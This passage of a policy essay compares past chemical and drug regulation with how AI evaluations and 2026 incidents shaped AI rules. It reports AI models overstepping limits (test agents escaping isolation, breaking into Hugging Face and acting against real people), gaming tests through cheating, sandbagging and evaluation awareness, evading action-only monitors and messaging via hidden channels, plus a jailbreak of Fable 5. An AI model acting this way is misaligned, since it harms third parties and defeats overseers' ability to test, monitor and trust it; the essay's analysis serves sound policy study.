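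The harm from restricting food irradiation was harder to see, because nobody can identify the people who got food poisoning for lack of it. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and it approved no new uses for years. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year by preventing illness. Hansen and Tickner answer that better hygiene could have achieved the same result. They also argue that mistaken rules can encourage useful inventions, such as new sweeteners, but this does little for the companies and patients those rules harm.

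### Limits of the comparison

Eighteen cases are too few to establish the effects of eight conditions, particularly when several of the conditions tend to occur together. Almost all the cases are American, and the US gives campaigners and companies unusual scope to challenge agencies in court. The cases are also famous, usually because someone was hurt, a product was popular or a lawsuit left good records.

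The largest gap in the record is cases where officials ignored a laboratory warning and the product proved harmless. If a chemical caused tumours in one experiment but stayed on sale and hurt nobody, there would have been no victims to sue, and historians would have had little reason to write about it. Without a count of such cases, nobody can say how often a laboratory warning justified a rule. Successful precautions are nearly as hard to count, because nobody can identify the people, if any, whom a ban on Tris or aldrin saved from cancer.

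## How AI evaluations and incidents have moved rules so far

An AI evaluation is to a model roughly what a cancer test in rats is to a chemical. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or finding and exploiting software flaws. Other evaluations test for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving users or cheating on tasks the model can't solve. Testers also measure safeguards by trying to get help the model is supposed to refuse. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a *jailbreak*.

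Testers often switch off some safeguards when they measure a model's capabilities, because if the model refused to help, they would learn only that the safeguards worked, not what it could do. Toxicologists give rats the highest dose the animals can tolerate for a similar reason.

Developers run most evaluations themselves before they release a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests, usually by agreement with the developer, and so do private groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

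### A company rule that acted on doubt

Several AI developers have published frameworks that set out in advance which test results would require stronger protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Under these frameworks, unlike under the Delaney clause, the company writes the rule, judges the result and can change the rule later.

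One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had ruled out that its earlier models had crossed this threshold. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model on May 22, 2025 under stricter protections, known as ASL-3. In one trial, described in Anthropic's technical report on the model, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those who had only the internet.

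The stricter protections included filters that block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had in effect put the burden of proof on itself, much as the 1938 drug law put it on manufacturers. The decision cost the company fairly little, because it could still sell the model and few customers wanted the help that the filters blocked. No US regulator could have required Anthropic to do this.

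### Laws based on predicted risks

The table lists the main government measures on advanced AI models and the reasons officials gave for each. Those reasons may differ from what persuaded the officials.

| Measure | Adopted | Form | Evidence officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | Statute | Predicted risks |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Statute | Predicted risks and an expert report |
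| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Statute | Predicted risks |
| US executive order on early access | June 2026 | Presidential order | AI capabilities in general |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Decision under a statute | Secret, apparently a jailbreak |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Statute | Predicted risks |

California's law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut the models down. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an analysis of what AI systems could do. He asked three experts to report on what the state should do instead.

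In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence for policy should include "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis". They include simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also warn that the science of AI evaluation is still immature, so they favour rules that produce more evidence, such as duties to publish safety information, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations and reports of harmful incidents. In the final version, published in June 2025, they cite companies' own test results as a sign that the risks had grown since their March draft.

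Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In the law's findings, legislators cite the expert group and the possibility of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but no disaster. Laboratory evidence therefore contributed to the law, mostly through the experts' report, but no single result prompted it.

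The law was also much easier to accept than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing, and the largest ones already published safety frameworks. Anthropic supported the law. Congress similarly passed the Delaney clause when officials believed it would change little.

That autumn Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots, after parents had blamed chatbots for the suicides of their teenage children. The other AI law, which California passed within a few weeks of this one, did not follow any deaths.

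Bommasani and colleagues reported that by June 2025, New York and Illinois were considering bills that would make developers publish plans for the most severe risks and undergo yearly outside audits. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that month, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December, saying it continued California's approach. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Illinois legislators usually adjourn at the end of May, so they had probably voted before that July's incidents became public.

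In Europe, the popularity of ChatGPT seems to have influenced AI law more than any test did. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use and had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still working on the law, and the final version of 2024 included duties for these models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Legislators listed possible harms, including help with weapons and loss of control, but did not rely on a disaster or a particular evaluation.

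Most of these statutes require developers to test models or disclose how they test them, and none withdraws a model because of a test result. These requirements cost companies much less than a ban would.

### An executive order prompted by one model's abilities

US federal policy changed after a company reported its model's capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. By May the White House was preparing to oversee releases of the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), although President Trump had taken office promising to free AI from government constraints.

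Trump nearly signed an order in May to set up a voluntary AI review. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after calls from the president's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some of them feared that the review could become a licensing system. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Twelve days later he signed a weaker version, which cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

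*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence.

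In the order, Trump gave only the general reason that advanced AI "capabilities" raise new questions of national security, and he did not mention Mythos, a test result or an incident. But the timing suggests that Mythos prompted the order, and Anthropic says that it worked with the government on the approach behind it for ten weeks, starting about two weeks after Mythos was announced. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that Mythos triggered the order. Laboratory evidence therefore best explains the order, since nobody had identified any victims of Mythos.

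Nobody outside government can check how officials now use such evidence. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for information about it in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details.

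### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

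The department probably made this decision under export powers that Congress enacted in 2018, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), although it had not published its legal basis. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of its security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

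The two sides agree that the decision followed a test. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Amazon had little reason to exaggerate a finding that could hurt its investment. Sacks, who defended the decision publicly, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

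Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the same tasks to less capable models, including some of its competitors', and several found the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model tested could do the same. The less capable models served as a control group, like the undosed rats in an animal test. If they can do the same damage, withdrawing Fable 5 achieves little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

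Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, saying in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, part of the same department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

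Nobody reported any harm from the jailbreak, so the order of events suggests that laboratory evidence prompted the decision. The officials' reasons are harder to judge because outsiders have only a secret letter and the public statements of people in a dispute. When the EPA suspended aldrin, by contrast, it had to defend a written record in court, so outsiders can see what it relied on. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed threshold.

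The government might also have treated another company differently. It was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Officials probably acted that week because of the Amazon result, but that may not be why they used such a severe measure.

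The case also affected OpenAI, which had received no order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues that Anthropic's example made the request hard to refuse. It also says the administration approved a general release in July. Officials have not said publicly what worried them.

### Tests that reached real systems

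The best-known AI incident of 2026 happened during an evaluation. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out, shared information through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

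The intruders reached a limited amount of private data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts. It disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand its significance.

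Other testers then reported incidents. On July 28 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent (a model that can take actions on its own) had done something unauthorised on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations. The next day Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that a mistake in its setup had let models attack a real website. According to OpenAI, the website had the same name as the fictional target. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Agents in tests also probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group.

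These incidents are more like the CDC's 2014 laboratory accidents than the elixir deaths. Hugging Face suffered a real break-in, but there are no reports of physical injuries, so for the public the incidents were near misses. They were also a kind of test result, because they showed what the models tended to do when they could not solve a task.

### What the incidents have changed

The incidents have most clearly changed companies' own practices. OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring what its models do. It called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and in September began urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. AISI and Anthropic opened their own investigations. The probing of Epoch AI's website does not appear to have led to any rule by itself.

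Members of Congress cited the Hugging Face incident immediately, but some of their proposals predated it. Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). On July 23, he and Representative Ted Lieu announced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. The act would require large developers to keep the ability to limit or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.

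Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft bill is dated July 13. The headline is slightly wrong, since the models had broken into Hugging Face by July 11, but the public did not know about the breach until July 16. The incident therefore gave the sponsors a better argument for a bill they had already written.

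Later proposals depended more on the incidents. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, six House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In September two others introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish security standards for AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) nevertheless described Washington as slow to respond. By early December Congress had not enacted any of these bills.

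One Senate effort followed a resignation rather than a test result or an incident. Three senators were negotiating a safety bill in September mainly because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and warned that self-improving AI might lead to human extinction, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The Hugging Face incident may have been a weak focusing event because its victim was a company, not a person. Campaigners had nothing comparable to the photograph of a dead child that officials used in 1937. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation.

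California did pass two related laws that September. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the incidents cannot have inspired them but may have made them easier to pass.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also used its existing powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The incidents are a likely reason for the inquiry, which has so far led to demands for information but no restrictions.

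Congress has been less successful at getting answers. After the Hugging Face break-in, two House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and the company refused to say, according to Fortune (2026). News then emerged that OpenAI's agents had also exchanged messages on a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while ignoring Congress, and whether that proved the need for mandatory rules. Pat Ryan, one of the two Democrats, had promised hearings if the party won the House, which it did in November.

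Most of the American rules would have done little about the model behind the Hugging Face incident. The executive order offers early access before a company releases a model, and OpenAI never planned to release this one. California's SB 53 makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but its definition of a critical safety incident, as enacted, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in that hurt nobody would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

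## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluations

Rules that apply only once a model is released did not cover the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Drug regulators step in earlier, before the first human trial. Whether AI evaluations could play a similar role depends partly on how many of the conditions that helped laboratory evidence in the past also hold for AI. It also depends on whether a model's test results are as trustworthy as tumour findings in rats.

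### Triggers and the burden of proof

AI companies have set their own triggers, but the main AI laws do not specify which test results would require a model to be taken off the market. The thresholds in these laws mostly determine which developers have to comply, for example by how much computing they used to train a model or how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues call these thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to keep the ability to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. The FDA cannot make that kind of change under the Delaney clause, as the ban on Red No. 3 showed.

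A published trigger would have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, because no rule defined a serious jailbreak.

In the US, the government still bears most of the burden of proof. The FDA can stop a first human trial, but the June executive order gives officials early access to a model without the power to block its release. Even the EU, which requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, does not require them to get approval before release.

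Britain has a skilled public tester, AISI, but no regulator to act on its findings. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The UK government also said that AISI's 2025 report on its test results was not meant to recommend policy. AISI is in much the same position as NIOSH, which could study vinyl chloride but not limit it, except that NIOSH had OSHA to act on its findings.

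### Who sees the evidence

AI companies have disclosed more about their products' dangers than the PVC makers who agreed to keep the Italian rat results secret. But outsiders still depend heavily on the AI companies' goodwill. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university whose chatbot had started opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed the fault, but nobody recorded it, because no rule required a record. The EU's reporting duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, and they would not have covered this chatbot. August, who audits AI systems, finds that most organisations keep no records of near misses.

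*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an older example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid looking for dangers, since an internal memo about a risk can help the other side in a lawsuit. Requiring companies to disclose only what they already know could give them even more reason not to look. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to assess risks as well as report them.

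In the chemical cases, independent testing mattered most when the results were reassuring, as Industrial Bio-Test's fabricated studies showed. AI has no equivalent of the laboratory rules that followed. OpenAI has suggested what an outside evaluator's report should contain, including how the evaluator checked that the model had not cheated or hidden an ability by refusing to answer. These standards are sensible, but they come from a company and nobody has to follow them.

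Outside testers also lack data. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about its models' behaviour comes from private conversations, which it usually cannot share.

### Measuring exposure before release

Those conversations give AI developers a detailed record of how people use the product, which toxicologists rarely had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company uses this record to predict how often a new model will answer badly. OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations, replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and count the bad answers. After release, they compare these predictions with the new model's real conversations.

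OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release. Across the models it studied, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. Despite these errors, OpenAI could compare its predictions with actual rates, which the CPSC could never do with its estimate of cancers from foam insulation.

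Outsiders can use a weaker version. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Outside testers without access to company data can therefore still do useful work, at least on common failures, though with less accuracy.

### Substitutes and safeguards

Users who lose access to one AI model can usually switch to another. That makes a withdrawal easier for them to accept, but the replacement may be just as dangerous, as Anthropic argued about the alternatives to Fable 5.

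Developers have no comparable substitute for their best model. August thinks no company or country can risk stopping first. The Montreal Protocol eased a similar problem for CFC makers by limiting their foreign competitors too, but AI has no such treaty.

Safeguards can make a product less dangerous without removing it from the market, as added vitamin C did for bacon. Unlike the vitamin C, AI safeguards have to withstand users who try to get around them. According to the UK government, AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards but several hours for a later model, about 40 times as long. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

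### When the test subject recognises the test

An AI model can pick up clues that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a rat's awareness of an experiment does not affect whether it develops tumours. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves well only in tests, good results reveal little about how it will behave in use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They asked each model to classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model scored highest.

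In 2025 Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

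A model can detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on six models. For each one, a simple classifier could use the model's internal signals to separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7.

Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves, and when it does, the model can look less safe. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look more dangerous than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

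A small experiment on newer models, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), had a more worrying result. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the author added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author calls the work very tentative. The result may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the line hinted at what the test measured as well as revealing that it was a test.

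Testers can make their tests harder for models to recognise. In OpenAI's simulation study, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and almost 100 per cent of conventional tests. Simulation works well for testing everyday behaviour but helps less with dangerous abilities, because few ordinary conversations involve building a weapon or escaping from a secure computer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

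### Models that are harder to monitor

If tests before release are unreliable, developers have to rely more on monitoring models in use. They commonly have a second AI system review a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how this kind of oversight might get worse.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed up in December with results from AISI's own tests. Many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to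 escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Chemical regulators had the opposite experience, because their instruments kept improving.

### A thousand clean trials

Even a model that cannot recognise tests could pass them by luck. Suppose it fails none of 1,000 independent trials. The highest failure rate *p* that still fits this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which

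(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

In 10 million similar uses, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures. More trials lower the limit in proportion:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that still fits | Failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

A laboratory can run a million AI trials far more easily than it can keep a million rats. But some failures are too rare to appear reliably even in a million trials. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a sample of a million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including.

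The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand slight variations on one question may amount to only a few independent trials. The calculation does not apply to deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps looking for a prompt that works and then reuses it.

### What a capability result leaves out

A test can show that a model can do something dangerous without showing that anyone will be hurt. Someone must also want to cause harm, gain access to the model, get past its safeguards and overcome the target's defences. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court made OSHA estimate the risk to workers at their actual exposures. Animal tests at several doses give regulators a starting point for such estimates, but AI testers have no established way to turn a score on a hacking test into an expected number of victims.

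The score may be wrong. AISI has caught models cheating in capability tests, and its figures for cheating are minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. When a configuration mistake made one test impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. A model might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Realistic tests carry their own risk. The agents that acted against real people during AISI's tests had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its work. The tighter controls make the tests safer but may also make them less realistic.

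AI results also go out of date quickly. The FDA could rely on 38-year-old studies of Red No. 3 because the dye was still the same chemical. By contrast, AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, about as long as one animal cancer test takes. Four days before writing about Fable 5.2, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested. A rule for AI therefore needs to require new tests for each important version, which is practical because many AI tests take hours or days.

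### Models with deliberate flaws

Researchers sometimes train a flaw into a model to find out whether their tests work. They call the result a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice that biologists breed to develop a human disease. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

These models are better than mice in one respect, because researchers know exactly which models have the flaw and can count how often a test misses it. They can also compare a flawed model with an otherwise identical copy.

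Mice are useful in research because they share much of their biology with people through common descent, and even then tests on rats misled scientists about thalidomide. A flaw that researchers add to an AI model with extra training has no such shared origin with one that develops during ordinary training, and it may work quite differently inside the model. A method that finds the added flaw may only be detecting traces of the extra training. Success on a deliberately flawed model is a reason to try the method on other models, but it does not prove that an ordinary model is safe.

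### How much evidence to require

Casper and colleagues warn that demanding strong evidence before making any rule can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying a substantive rule but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

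Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the US only one, a government AI institute. California and other states have since required some of the others. They expect critics to object that such reports could lead to stricter rules later, and reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

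The original Toxic Substances Control Act supports their warning, because the EPA usually needed signs of danger before it could order tests. But reports alone may not change much, as the published rat studies of DBCP showed.

People who want more evidence before regulating AI fear that legislators will write expensive rules for the wrong danger. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once we understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Bommasani and 16 others argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that five of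 the 17 had industry ties that the article did not list. Those ties are a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

The swine flu vaccination programme and the Delaney clause support some of these fears. They are evidence against costly or rigid measures, but not much evidence against making companies report what they find.

Disagreement over bans and other costly measures is mostly about how bad the first disaster could be. Governments can wait and correct their mistakes if early harms from AI are likely to be small and easy to notice, but if the first serious failure could kill very many people, governments need to act before it happens. Past data cannot settle how bad that failure could be, because nothing comparable has happened.

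Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between the two. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and institutions will determine how fast its effects spread. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for one of their projects. If they are right about this gap, tests made up of easily checked tasks will make models look more capable than they are in practice.

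Some people expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse. In their view, an evaluation is most useful as a warning to defenders. When a test shows that a model can find software flaws, for example, companies can fix those flaws before attackers get a similar model. This works less well for an engineered virus, because vaccines and hospital beds take much longer to prepare than a software update.

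### Approval before release

Some people would put the burden of proof on developers. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and two senators later proposed a licensing body. A system like drug approval could work in stages. A developer would submit test results before using a powerful model widely inside the company, then try it with small groups of outside users, and finally apply for general release. The regulator could refuse approval because evidence was missing, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, without proving that the model was dangerous.

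Critics of licensing say it would favour large companies, which can afford long applications, and give officials a power they could abuse. The dispute over Fable 5 makes the second objection more convincing, since the government stopped a product without publishing its evidence. Approval can also delay benefits. Kapoor and colleagues discuss slow clinical trials as an obstacle to AI's benefits in medicine and ask how to speed up drug testing, so they would probably not want to copy the drug approval system unchanged.

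It is also hard in practice to evaluate AI models the way the FDA evaluates drugs. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use at a particular dose, and the drug then stays the same, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and its developer may replace it within months. The FDA can also compare patients who take a drug with patients who do not, but there is no agreed standard for judging a model safe.

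A weaker form of approval, like that in the 1938 drug law, would avoid some of these problems. A developer could release a model after a fixed period unless the government objected. Officials would have time to read the evidence and the power to stop a model, but a release would not have to wait for their decision. August proposes a still weaker system, in which developers would register models before release, report incidents by a fixed deadline and let independent auditors inspect their testing as well as their products. This system would have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a model.

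### Whether a disaster would produce good rules

A good safety record is weak evidence against failures that have not had time to happen. Casper and colleagues fear that governments will wait for AI's "Chernobyl moment" before acting. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that those successes had led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

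Others hope that a visible but limited disaster would make legislators act. The elixir deaths are the best historical example, but their cause was clear and the remedy was obvious. After an AI disaster, both might be unclear. Investigators might have to work out which model was involved, who had altered it and whether the attacker could have succeeded without it. The company with the best evidence might also be the one most harmed by sharing it.

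Smaller incidents have not yet had the same effect, although OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of them by late September 2026, according to August.

After a disaster, legislators would probably turn to whatever proposals were ready, whether or not they suited that disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, could help if a model went out of control on a company's own computers, but it would do little if criminals were running a downloaded model on theirs.
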